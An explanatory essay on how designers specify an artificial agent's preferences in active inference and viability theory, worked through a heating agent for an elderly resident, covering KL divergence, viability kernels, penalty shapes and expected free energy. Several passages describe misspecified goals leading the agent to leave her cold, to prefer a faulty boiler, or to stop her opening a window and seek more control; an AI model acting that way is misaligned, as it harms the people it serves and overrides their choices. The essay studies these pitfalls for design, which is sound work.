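# Specifying an agent's preferences: viable states, preference distributions and the risk of wrong priors

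## What it means to give an agent preferences

An artificial agent takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. An agent that plans compares several courses of action before starting one, so it needs a standard for judging which results are better. The designer has to supply this standard, which researchers call the agent's preferences. The term refers to a mathematical ranking of the possible results and doesn't imply that the agent feels or enjoys anything.

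A designer can write an agent's preferences as a set of acceptable states that the agent must not leave, or as a probability distribution that gives desired outcomes high probability. Active inference, a framework that treats perception, planning and action as inference with one probabilistic model, uses a distribution. Karl Friston and others proposed it in neuroscience as a theory of how living things perceive and act, and it remains contested as a theory of the brain. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, said in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that few neuroscientists now dispute that brains predict their sensory input, but that the claim that the same machinery guides action is more controversial. An engineer can use the mathematics to build a heating controller whether or not the theory is right about brains.

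### An agent that heats a house

Take an agent that controls the heating for an elderly resident who lives alone. At any hour the house is in one of three states: cold, comfortable or hot. The agent has no direct access to the state. It has a thermometer in the hall that reads low, middle or high, and the hall is sometimes warmer or cooler than the rooms she sits in, so the reading (the observation) is only a clue. Each hour the agent can turn the heating on or leave it off. A policy, in active inference, is a sequence of such actions: "on, on, off", say. (In reinforcement learning, the most common way of training agents, the same word means a rule that gives the probability of each action.)

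To plan, the agent needs a generative model, a probabilistic model of how states of the world change and produce observations. *One Agent per Zone* (2026), which applies active inference to heating and ventilation in multi-zone buildings, lists the parts a designer specifies. A likelihood mapping gives the probability of each observation in each state. For the house, suppose a low reading has probability 0.8 when the house is cold, 0.1 when it is comfortable and 0 when it is hot. A transition model gives the probability of the next state after each action. For example, an hour of heating might make a cold house comfortable with probability 0.8. The last part, the preference distribution, encodes the outcomes the agent should seek.

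The model is "generative" because the agent can run it forwards to predict observations. The agent can also run it backwards to infer hidden states from observations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent near a heat source, which infers the source's temperature (the hidden state) from the sensation of warmth (the observation). The model can differ from the real mechanism that produces the observations, which *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) calls the generative process. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. The drone's goal is harmless, but because its map is wrong, it sets the pizza down in traffic.

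### Surprise and KL divergence

Before checking the thermometer one winter morning, the agent gives cold a probability of 0.5, comfortable 0.4 and hot 0.1 (the resident sometimes leaves the oven on). A low reading has probability 0.8 if it is cold, 0.1 if it is comfortable and 0 if it is hot, so its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.44.

The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and it measures how badly the model predicted the observation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A low reading here has a surprise of −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats. An observation with a probability of 1 would have a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 would have a surprise of 4.6 nats. Da Costa and colleagues add that the term does not mean the agent consciously experiences surprise.

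The other quantity compares whole distributions. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) of a distribution Q from a distribution P is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s)],

summed over all states s. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. As Levine explains it, the divergence is the extra surprise, on average, of an observer who believes that the states come from P when they really come from Q.

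Suppose the designer's preference distribution, P*, gives cold 0.1, comfortable 0.8 and hot 0.1. The divergence of the agent's morning belief from P* is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.53 nats.

With the two distributions swapped the answer is 0.39, so the order matters, and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

### Two jobs for the word "prior"

In statistics, a prior is what someone considers probable before seeing the evidence. The agent's morning estimate is this kind of prior, a belief prior. When the thermometer reads low, the agent revises the estimate by multiplying each state's probability by the probability of a low reading in that state, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

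| State | Belief prior | Belief after a low reading | Preference distribution P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Comfortable | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Hot | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Although the active inference literature also calls P* a prior, or "prior preferences", the low reading correctly left the last column unchanged. P* specifies that the house should be comfortable, not that it probably is, so a cold morning is no evidence against it. The reading widened the gap between belief and preference from 0.53 nats to 1.81, and if the belief is right, the agent can close the gap only by heating the house.

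The usual name for these preferences is "fixed priors", which Kulveit calls a "super unfortunate choice of terminology". He uses body temperature as an example. On the active inference account, evolution has fixed an animal's prediction about its own temperature, so an animal that gets cold cannot update its model to expect a lower temperature. The prediction error persists until the animal acts to warm itself.

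Confusing the two kinds of prior can distort the agent's beliefs, as the house example shows. Suppose a programmer mistakenly uses P* as the belief prior. The agent then starts each morning from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and a low reading brings it only to even odds between cold and comfortable, whereas the correct prior gave 0.91 for cold. This is literally wishful thinking, and Kulveit suspects that something like it happens in people. He argues that if brains use the same machinery for predicting and wanting, people should have some trouble telling what they wish for from what they expect. He thinks this would explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued.

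A simulated heating agent illustrates the difference between preferences and beliefs. Boik, Esterhuysen and colleagues (2025), in *EcoNet*, built an active inference thermostat for a one-room household, with three actions (heat, cool, off) and synthetic weather data. The user sets the preferences: 18 °C when the room is occupied and 16 °C when it is empty. In one run the agent began with no information about how the room warms and cools and had to learn this from observation. By day 40 it kept as close to the targets as an agent that had an accurate model from the start. It had revised its beliefs about the room, but the targets were still those the user had set. Boik and colleagues had also deliberately made the heating and cooling equipment too weak, so that even the agent with the accurate model missed its targets by a total of 22 degrees over the twelve steps of an average day (with no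 equipment at all, the total was 64). Repeated failure did not lower the targets either. An agent should revise a belief that keeps proving wrong, but these targets were what the household had asked for.

### Why anyone would write a goal as a probability

Active inference is appealing because it uses the same mathematics for beliefs and goals, even though, as Levine puts it, we judge beliefs by what is true and goals by what is good. It treats a goal as "a prediction the agent works to make true", in Levine's words. An agent can reduce the mismatch between prediction and observation through perception, which changes the prediction, or through action, which changes the world. In Kulveit's example, someone whose hand is empty predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. They can correct the error by dropping the prediction or by reaching for the cup, but if the prediction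 is fixed, they can only reach.

The prediction has to be fixed for this to work. An agent that merely tried to avoid surprise, measured against its own revisable predictions, would do best in the most predictable place it could find, and critics of the theory have long pointed out that this is a dark and quiet room. The heating agent could likewise let the house go cold, learn to expect cold, and meet no surprises for the rest of the winter. Measured against P*, though, a cold house carries a surprise of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, every hour, however well the agent foresaw it. (Active inference also credits a policy for the information it is likely to bring, and this too discourages hiding in the dark.)

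*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* objects to merging beliefs with desires because they differ in "direction of fit": a belief ought to change to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. It argues that a theory that explains behaviour with a single predictive model loses this distinction but still needs it. *Active Inference* (2026), which applies the framework to agency in AI systems, replies that the distinction survives because an agent can represent that it is in one state while preferring an outcome that has not come about. The reply seems right for an engineered agent, since the designer stores beliefs and P* separately and only the beliefs respond to evidence. This does not settle whether brains also store them separately.

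*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) makes a more technical criticism of how active inference handles preferences. If the designer wants one particular outcome, the agent can act as if it had already observed that outcome and infer which actions probably led to it, which is ordinary Bayesian inference. This method does not directly accommodate a distribution over desired outcomes, so other approaches add a variable that represents success. Active inference instead combines the desired distribution with the generative model into a new reference function, and the paper attributes several problems in the theory to that step. The criticism does not rule out expressing goals as a distribution, but it is a reason to give that distribution its own symbol, P*, as Torresan and colleagues do.

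Reinforcement learning serves the same purpose with a reward, a number that the agent receives and learns to maximise over time. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, write that reward belongs to the environment, so each environment must provide its own, whereas an active inference agent carries its preferences into any environment. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) likewise ties rewards to outcomes and makes preferences an attribute of the agent's beliefs. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, acknowledge that a reward can be read as the logarithm of a preference probability, which narrows the difference. But they point out that an agent that maximises reward still tries to spend all its time in the best state, whereas one that matches a distribution tries to visit states in proportion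 to their probabilities. An agent that matched the P* above exactly would therefore leave the house cold a tenth of the time, which a designer who wrote 0.1 to mean "tolerable if it can't be helped" may not have intended.

### From an intention to a distribution

Active inference replaces the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. Unless the agent learns these preferences from experience, which brings its own difficulties, somebody still has to specify their distribution. Sajid and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that active inference bypasses the problem of specifying reward, which they illustrate with a thermostat by asking whether the agent should get a positive reward only for turning on the heating in winter. Torresan and colleagues write that the designer must specify the distribution in advance, because active inference agents in general cannot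 learn what they should do, and they find that the literature has largely overlooked how to specify it.

The family told the designer something like "keep her well". To turn this into P*, the designer chooses a quantity the agent can estimate, in this case room temperature. The designer then divides temperature into three states, decides where comfortable begins, and assigns each state a probability. Choosing temperature leaves out her health, her company and her wish to have a window open on a mild afternoon, and the later steps don't restore them.

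Suppose the designer sets the lower limit of the comfortable range at 18 degrees, but this resident, who is frail, needs 21. The agent learns how the house behaves and holds it at 18 all winter, which leaves her cold. The agent measures only a small divergence, because 18 degrees is within its preferred range. If she says she is freezing, the agent can't take that into account, because its model has no observation for her complaints. If the error had been in a belief instead, such as the belief that the radiators warm up slowly, the house would have overshot for a few days and a learning agent would have corrected the belief from the temperature readings. A better generative model would not correct the threshold and would make the agent more reliable at keeping the house at 18.

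The two errors can look alike from the outside. A neighbour who finds the heating off on a cold night cannot tell whether the agent believes the house is warm or has a preference distribution that favours cold. Levine notes that behaviour cannot settle such questions, even in principle, without further assumptions, because many combinations of model and goal produce the same behaviour. Someone with access to the internals of an active inference agent can inspect its beliefs and P*. But they would see only the numbers the designer wrote, and to find the mistake they would have to ask her what she intended.

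A designer who distrusts probabilities might set limits instead, requiring the house to stay between 18 and 24 degrees. This avoids the problem of the house being cold a tenth of the time, but the designer still has to choose the lower limit of 18 degrees.

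## Viable states: a goal stated as limits to stay within

Limits of 18 and 24 degrees separate acceptable temperatures in the house from unacceptable ones, but don't rank the acceptable ones. This way of stating a goal comes from physiology. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could check. He pointed out in *Design for a Brain* (1952) that an animal's matter and energy outlast its death, so their persistence can't distinguish a live animal from a dead one. He instead defined an animal as alive as long as certain variables stay within limits that depend on its species. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30.

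Ashby called these the essential variables, and he proposed finding them by experiment. The experimenter starts members of a species from many different states and watches how each variable changes. Some variables return to their earlier values after a large disturbance, but in the essential ones the deviation grows until the animal has become very different from what it was. The essential variables are also linked, so when a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too and its body cools to room temperature. Ashby conceded that the line between essential and inessential is blurred, and asked only for a rough order of importance.

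The viable set contains the states in which every essential variable is within its limits:

V = {x : aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every essential variable i}.

For the house, with temperature as the only such variable, V is everything from 18 to 24 degrees.

An agent may regulate its own body, as an animal does, or something outside it, as the heating agent does with a living room. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, cover both cases by defining a "good set" over the joint states of agent and environment. One of their examples is a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. They argue that an observer or designer imposes the good set from outside, and that it is not a physical property of the system because it concerns what should happen. This seems to conflict with Ashby's claim to find the limits in the animal, but his experiments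 show only where the animal dies, and the biologist decided that staying alive is what counts.

### The viability kernel

An agent can be inside the limits now and already have no way of staying there. Suppose the house is at 20 °C, the tank holds 3 units of fuel, and the next delivery is 5 hours away. Heating uses 1 unit an hour and holds the temperature steady, while each hour without heating lowers it by 2 degrees. The fuel covers only three of the five hours, so the house will be at 16 °C when the delivery arrives, whichever hours the agent chooses to heat. If the agent burns its fuel first, the temperature stays at 18 °C or above for four hours, and thermometer readings during that time would not reveal the problem.

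The viability kernel is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system in the viable set indefinitely. The term comes from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed. Aubin and Frankowska (1992), in *Set-Valued Analysis, Viability Theory and Partial Differential Inclusions*, call a closed set viable if, from every state in it, at least one path stays in the set forever. If a closed set is not viable, its kernel is its largest closed viable subset, which may be empty.

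For the house, write T for the temperature, F for the fuel and D for the hours until delivery, and assume that each delivery lasts until the next. A temperature of 24 or below is then in the kernel if

T − 2 × max(0, D − F) ≥ 18.

With the delivery five hours away, the condition gives these minimum temperatures:

| Fuel in the tank | Lowest temperature in the kernel |
|---|---|
| 5 units | 18 °C |
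| 4 units | 20 °C |
| 3 units | 22 °C |
| 2 units | 24 °C |
| 1 unit or none | No temperature within the limits |

At 20 degrees with 3 units of fuel, the house is in the viable set but outside the kernel. The designer put no limit on fuel, and the resident doesn't care how much is in the tank, but an agent that doesn't track it can't tell whether the house can stay within the limits.

The kernel also depends on what the agent can do. If it can ring the supplier and get the lorry there in four hours instead of five, the same house is barely back inside the kernel. But the definition requires only that one course of action succeed, so it doesn't account for bad luck. If the lorry might be an hour late, a house at 20 degrees needs 5 units to be sure of staying at 18 or above.

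Controls that can change only slowly also shrink the kernel. In the example that opens Aubin and Frankowska's paper, consumption of a scarce good grows in proportion to itself unless a price restrains it, and the price can rise only at a limited rate. If the price is too low when consumption nears its upper limit, consumption will exceed that limit even if the price rises as fast as it can. Similarly, a house with slow radiators can get too cold when the temperature outside falls quickly at night.

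Aubin asks whether a good course of action exists, while McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, study whether a given agent will take it, using equations that already include the agent's behaviour. They simulated a cell with two molecules, each of which speeds up production of the other. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, and it bursts if the two together exceed 20. Using a million starting points, they divided the viable region into one part where the cell survives and three where it eventually dies, one for each limit. The cells that burst were heading for the same stable balance as the survivors (concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7), and would have reached it if there had been no upper limit. Similarly, a heating agent that overshoots to 26 degrees while bringing a cold house back to 21 takes the house outside its limits, even though the house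 could have stayed within them.

### Three ways to write the limits

A designer who has settled on 18 and 24 degrees still has to turn them into something the agent can calculate with. The most literal version is a hard edge:

c(T) = 0 if 18 ≤ T ≤ 24, and ∞ otherwise.

Inside the range, the cost gives the agent no reason to act. Aubin and Frankowska describe a matching style of control, which they call "heavy", in which the controls change only when leaving them alone is no longer viable. In their price example, this means holding the price steady until it is almost too late and then raising it as fast as possible. If the heating agent has any reason to save fuel, it will let the house cool to 18 degrees and hold it there all winter, where a small draught is enough to push it below the limit. The formula is worse outside the range, because it assigns the same cost to 17 degrees and 5 degrees,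 so an agent that can't avoid a breach has no reason to keep it small.

A set point with a growing cost avoids this:

c(T) = (T − 21)².

Now the agent always prefers to be nearer 21, weakly at 20 and strongly at 15. But 18 is no longer a limit. An hour at 15 degrees carries a penalty of 36, the same as four hours at 18, so the agent will accept either in place of the other, though a doctor might not.

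Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, a review of how artificial agents might monitor and regulate their internal states, proposes a compromise with a preferred range and soft edges. Each variable vᵢ adds a penalty Φ for leaving its range, with a weight ρᵢ for its importance, and the agent subtracts the total from its reward for the task:

r = r_task − λ Σ ρᵢ Φ(vᵢ; v_min, v_max).

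Candia-Rivera suggests that this may ensure that success at the task cannot make up for serious internal instability. Whether it does depends on the shape of Φ. Suppose the penalty is the square of the number of degrees below 18, λ and ρ are 1, and the agent gains 3 points an hour in saved fuel for every degree it lets the house drop. At d degrees below the limit, its net gain is 3d − d², which is greatest at d = 1.5, so the house settles at 16.5. A larger λ brings the house closer to 18 but still leaves it below, because a squared penalty is almost flat just outside the limit and the fuel saved by a small enough breach always outweighs it. A linear penalty of more than 3 points a degree would hold the house at 18.

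The third version comes from a theory of how animals learn. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive as its distance from a set point, combined over all its regulated variables:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Here hᵢ is the current value of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control the curvature. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

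r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁).

Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1. With n = 4, m = 2 and temperature as the only variable, the drive is the squared distance from 21, which makes the three versions easy to compare.

| Temperature | Cost with a hard edge | Cost with a set point | Reward for warming by one degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 °C | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 17 °C | ∞ | 16 | 7 |
| 15 °C | ∞ | 36 | 11 |

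The last column rises as the house gets colder, just as food is worth more to a hungrier animal. But the agent is rewarded only for change, so an hour at a steady 15 degrees earns zero, the same as an hour at a steady 21. If someone leaves the front door open and the house drops from 21 to 15 in an hour, the agent loses 36 points. It gets all 36 back when it reheats the house, whether it does so at once or leaves the resident cold for eight hours first.

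Keramati and Gutkin's remedy is discounting, which means counting a reward for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9 an hour, reheating at once brings the total to −3.6, and waiting eight hours brings it to −20.5. They prove that this holds generally, and in discrete time the proof is short. Multiply each reward by γᵗ, add them up, and the terms regroup as

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

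The agent can't change the starting drive, D₀, so when γ is below 1, maximizing reward is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of future drives. When γ equals 1, the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one, so the drives in between don't affect the total. A designer who copies the drive-reduction reward but leaves out the discount has therefore specified a different goal.

Needs also interfere with one another. Warming the house from 18 to 21 earns 9 points if nothing else is wrong. If the air is also stale, 4 units from its own set point, the drive starts at √(3⁴ + 4⁴) = 18.4 and warming reduces it only to 16, which earns 2.4. Keramati and Gutkin want this effect, because animals respond less to one need when another is pressing. In a heating agent with a broken ventilator, the unrepaired fault would reduce the reward for warming the house, and a modest saving on fuel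 might then outweigh it.

The drive function is good at getting an agent to act before a deviation occurs. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a cue before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared, and when the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that could respond to the cue or do nothing also learned to respond, because responding led to smaller deviations. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) likewise reports that such agents learn to prevent life-threatening deviations. A heating agent of this kind could learn to warm the house before a forecast frost, but it would overheat the house when the forecast was wrong.

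### The dark room problem

Keramati and Gutkin point out that drive can also be read as surprise, so that a state far from the set point counts as improbable. This reading raises the dark-room puzzle again. An agent that only avoided surprise ought to stay in a dark, predictable room, but animals go out and forage, and many of them play.

The usual reply is that a creature's surprise depends on the states in which its kind can live. A mouse in a dark box predicts darkness with a probability of 0.99, so seeing darkness carries a surprise of 0.01 nats. Some hours later its blood sugar has fallen to a level that a healthy mouse has one time in a thousand, which carries a surprise of 6.9 nats. The box is therefore unsurprising only until the mouse gets hungry. A cave fish has different viable states, which include living in the dark.

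This answers the puzzle as posed. The objection is that the answer depends entirely on the probabilities, and nobody can use "minimise surprise" to predict what the mouse will do until someone has specified them. As a biological explanation, this can become circular: the mouse leaves the box, so it must have expected to be fed. Ashby's experiments partly avoid this problem, because they find the limits by disturbing the animal and seeing whether it recovers, without reference to what it seeks. A designer can't use this method for the heating problem, because it would mean chilling the resident until she stopped recovering. The designer has to get her lower limit from her or her doctor and write it in.

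Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, tried to get an agent to learn its preferences instead. They tested it on Flappy Bird, a video game in which a bird must flap to stay up and steer between pipes. The game has no dark room, because a bird that does nothing falls. The agent received the positions of the bird and the pipes, but not the score. It also received a signal that was 1 while it was in the game and 0 when it was not, and it kept a running estimate of how often the signal was 1. Even before the agent had any skill, the bird lasted between about 19 and 62 time steps, which was long enough for the agent to expect a 1 and be surprised by a 0. From then on, minimising surprise meant staying in the game, and the agent survived for longer with practice.

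Part of this agent's specification came from its experience, since nobody told it to prefer 1 to 0. But Ovalle and Lucas chose the signal, and in Flappy Bird staying in the game is nearly the same as playing well. If a heating agent had a signal for its own continued operation, any temperature that didn't damage its circuits would satisfy its preferences. Ovalle and Lucas acknowledge that there is no established way to decide which internal variables an artificial agent should have.

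### What a designer can get wrong

The list of variables may be too short. In McShaffrey and Beer's definition, the viable region extends uniformly along every dimension without a limit, so every value of a variable the designer forgets is acceptable. If the heating agent also controls the air vents, it will learn that closing them saves fuel, and the air will get worse while the temperature stays perfect. Animals have some protection against this because their essential variables are linked, so trouble in one eventually appears in the others, but the variables on a designer's list may not be linked in this way. Nor can a designer simply copy the list from nature, since it is still unclear how to observe an animal's drive function, according to the 2023 study of sodium appetite.

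Limits can also be too wide, and this mistake is hard to notice because it makes the agent look better. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of joint states, inside the good set, that the system never leaves once it is there. An agent that passes for one good set therefore passes for every larger one. Widen the range to between 5 and 40 degrees and almost any heating system qualifies. Their theorem adds that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently, but they admit that this covers a doorstop, whose "beliefs" never change. Passing the test means little unless the limits were right to begin with. (The test is also lenient about luck. It requires only that some starting states work, and the theorem is for systems without randomness, which leaves out a house in real weather.)

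Limits that are too narrow at least fail visibly. Ashby noted that many thermostats never settle completely but keep oscillating slightly and regularly around their set point. If the temperature swings by half a degree and the designer allows only a tenth, the agent will breach its limits every few minutes however well it works. Narrow limits also make ordinary activities count as disturbances. If the resident opens a window on a mild afternoon, the temperature leaves its band, and an agent with enough control over the house has a reason to shut the window or stop her opening it. Goals of this kind attract safety researchers partly because they set an upper limit, so an agent that has enough heat has no reason to seek more. But a band that is very hard to hold again gives the agent a reason to seek more control.

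Finally, the set may have an empty kernel, meaning that no agent could stay within it. This can happen even when each limit is sensible, for instance if the resident needs at least 21 degrees and the boiler can't deliver more than 19 in January. Under a hard edge, every plan then has the same infinite penalty, so the agent has no basis for choosing the least bad one. With a growing penalty, the agent still gains from every degree nearer the set point, but nobody learns that the goal was impossible. An agent that computes the kernel can warn people in advance. With 3 units of fuel and five hours to go, it can calculate that the house will fall below 18 before the lorry arrives, and tell the family while there is still time to bring a heater.

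## How a probability distribution acts as a goal

When a plan could lead to several different states, its predicted outcomes form a distribution. An agent can compare such plans by measuring how far each predicted distribution is from the preference distribution. Limits alone give the agent little help with this comparison.

From here on, the heating agent's P* assigns probability 0.09 to cold, 0.90 to comfortable and 0.01 to hot. The designer has raised the probability of comfortable from 0.80 and now treats a hot house as much worse than a cold one.

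### The three terms of expected free energy

An active inference agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, G, and a lower score is better. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) gives the current form. For one future hour,

G = KL[Q(s|π) ‖ P*(s)] + E[H(P(o|s))] − E[KL(Q(θ|o,s) ‖ Q(θ))],

and the score of a longer policy is the sum over its hours. Q(s|π) is the agent's prediction of the state under policy π, and E is an average over what the agent predicts. H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution, which is high when its outcomes are hard to predict. θ stands for the numbers inside the model, such as the transition probabilities.

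The first term is the risk, the KL divergence of the predicted states from P*. It doesn't mean danger or uncertainty in the everyday sense, since a house that is certain to be cold has a high risk. If the house is cold now and an hour of heating makes it comfortable with probability 0.8, the risk of turning the heating on is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.09) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.90) ≈ 0.065 nats.

If a house without heating stays cold for certain, the risk of leaving it off is −ln 0.09, or 2.408.

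The second term, ambiguity, is high when a policy leads to states in which observations are noisy. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of reducing ambiguity by switching on a light in the dark. Suppose the hall thermometer is right with probability 0.8 in every state. When the house is cold or hot, a wrong reading is always "middle", but when the house is comfortable, a wrong reading is equally likely to be "low" or "high". The readings then have an entropy of 0.50 nats in a cold or hot house and 0.64 nats in a comfortable one. The ambiguity term therefore counts slightly against comfort because of the thermometer's errors, which are unrelated to the resident's preferences.

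The last term, which the agent subtracts, is the information it expects to gain about its own model (often called novelty). Suppose the agent thinks the radiators are equally likely to be strong, warming a cold house with probability 0.95, or weak, warming it with probability 0.65. The average is the 0.8 used above. The agent expects to gain 0.077 nats of information about the radiators by turning the heating on, and none by leaving it off.

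| | Turn heating on | Leave it off |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.065 | 2.408 |
| Ambiguity | 0.611 | 0.500 |
| Expected information gain | 0.077 | 0 |
| G (risk + ambiguity − gain) | 0.599 | 2.908 |
| Probability of the policy | 0.91 | 0.09 |

### From scores to an action

The last row comes from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities:

Q(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′)),

where the sum runs over all the policies under consideration. Here exp(−0.599) is 0.549 and exp(−2.908) is 0.055, and dividing each by their total gives 0.91 and 0.09.

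When policies are longer than one step, several of them begin with the same action, and the usual rule is to add up their probabilities. If "off, on" has probability 0.4 and "on, on" and "on, off" have 0.3 each, the agent turns the heating on, although the most probable policy starts by leaving it off. Adding up probabilities can help an agent that ranks policies badly. Torresan and colleagues found that some agents in a simulated maze rated a failing route above the successful ones but still usually reached the goal, because the successful routes together gave enough probability to the right first move.

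These agents keep no record of their own actions, so the softmax also includes a term for how well each policy explains the observations so far. They infer their past actions partly from how good the rest of each policy looks, so their preferences affect their beliefs about the past.

Designers can also multiply G by a precision parameter before the softmax. When the precision is high, the agent chooses the best policy almost every time. A designer can instead have the agent draw a policy at random from these probabilities. This adds exploration, but with the numbers above, the agent would leave a cold house unheated about one time in eleven.

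### Rewards as preferences

A designer who already has a reward for each state can convert it into a preference distribution. As *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) puts it, the distribution can be understood as proportional to an exponentiated reward:

P*(s) = exp(r(s)/T) / Σ exp(r(s′)/T).

This is a Boltzmann distribution with temperature T, a term from physics that doesn't refer to the temperature of the house. With T = 1, rewards of 0 for comfortable, −2.30 for cold and −4.50 for hot give the P* above. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change P*.

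Gottwald and Braun explain where the exponential comes from in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*. Suppose someone throws many dice and reports only that the average was 2. Many distributions of faces fit this report. The one that could have arisen in the most ways has the highest entropy, and it has the Boltzmann form. Similarly, of all the distributions over the house's states that give a particular expected reward, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy.

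Substituting the formula into the risk term shows what the agent is trading off:

T × risk = −(expected reward) − T × (entropy of the predicted states) + a constant.

Lowering the risk therefore means raising the expected reward or making the state of the house harder to predict, and T sets the relative weight of the two.

### Two boilers

Suppose the agent can choose between two boilers. One keeps the house comfortable every hour. The other is faulty, and in any given hour it leaves the house cold with probability 0.09, comfortable with probability 0.90 and hot with probability 0.01.

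| | Reliable boiler | Faulty boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.105 | 0 |
| Expected log preference, E[ln P*(s)] | −0.105 | −0.358 |

The faulty boiler has zero risk because its outcomes match P* exactly. The reliable one has a risk of −ln 0.90 because its outcomes are comfortable more often than P* specifies. An agent that minimises risk therefore chooses the faulty boiler, while one that maximises the expected log preference chooses the reliable one. The entropy of the faulty boiler's outcomes, 0.358 nats, accounts for all of its advantage. With the hall thermometer, ambiguity favours the faulty boiler by another 0.014 nats.

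The designer meant the 0.09 as a tolerance, but it has become a target, and over a 100-day winter the faulty boiler would leave the resident cold for about 216 hours. The agent benefits from not knowing in advance which hours will be cold, not from the cold hours themselves. If it let the house go cold and hot on a fixed timetable, in the same proportions, its average risk would be 0.358 an hour, worse than steady comfort, because it would have predicted cold with certainty in each cold hour.

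Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call these two ways of using P* the divergence objective and the evidence objective. They fitted a predicted distribution to a desired one with two peaks. The evidence objective produced a very narrow spike at the higher peak, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost perfectly. They connect the divergence objective's behaviour to probability matching, which has long puzzled psychologists. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another pays off 10%, people often choose the second about a tenth of the time. They then win 82% of the time on average, but would win 90% if they always chose the first.

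Millidge and colleagues defend the divergence objective because it makes an agent curious. Entropy in future observations can come from noise or from something the agent could learn, so an agent that seeks entropy also seeks information. They concede that matching does worse in simple, unchanging tasks, but suggest that the extra exploration may compensate when the environment is complicated or keeps changing. That seems plausible for an agent in an unfamiliar building, but it is a weak reason to prefer the faulty boiler. If the agent can see the state of the house directly, the information it expects to gain by looking is equal to the 0.358 nats of entropy. However, it learns only what the boiler has just done, which it would have known in advance with the other boiler.

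The difference in G is small. With ambiguity included, the softmax gives the faulty boiler a probability of 0.53, so a modest saving on fuel could make the agent favour the other boiler if P* covered fuel. Raising the precision of the softmax would make the agent choose the faulty boiler almost every time. The designer has to change P* to change which boiler ranks first.

### Sharper preferences and zeros

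Lowering T sharpens P*, concentrating the probability on the state with the highest reward. The table keeps the rewards and the two boilers fixed.

| T | Cold | Comfortable | Hot | Risk of reliable boiler | Risk of faulty boiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.703 | 0.074 | 0.352 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.157 |
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.651 |

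The reliable boiler ranks higher once T falls below about 0.71. But at every T above zero, some less faulty boiler would match P* exactly. At T = 0.5, that boiler would leave the house cold for about 24 hours of the winter, which a family might accept.

Sharpening also reduces curiosity. Differences in reward enter G divided by T, while ambiguity and information gain stay as they were, so at a low T the agent has little reason to find out how the radiators work unless that helps it keep the house comfortable. (Experiments that vary P* in this way come later.)

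A designer who never wants a hot house might go further and assign it a probability of zero. A policy with any nonzero chance q of leading to a hot house then gets a term q ln(q/0), which is infinite however small q is. If the resident sometimes leaves the oven on, every policy has some chance of leading to a hot house, so the agent has no more basis for choosing than it had under a hard edge. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every probability in their distributions to be strictly positive.

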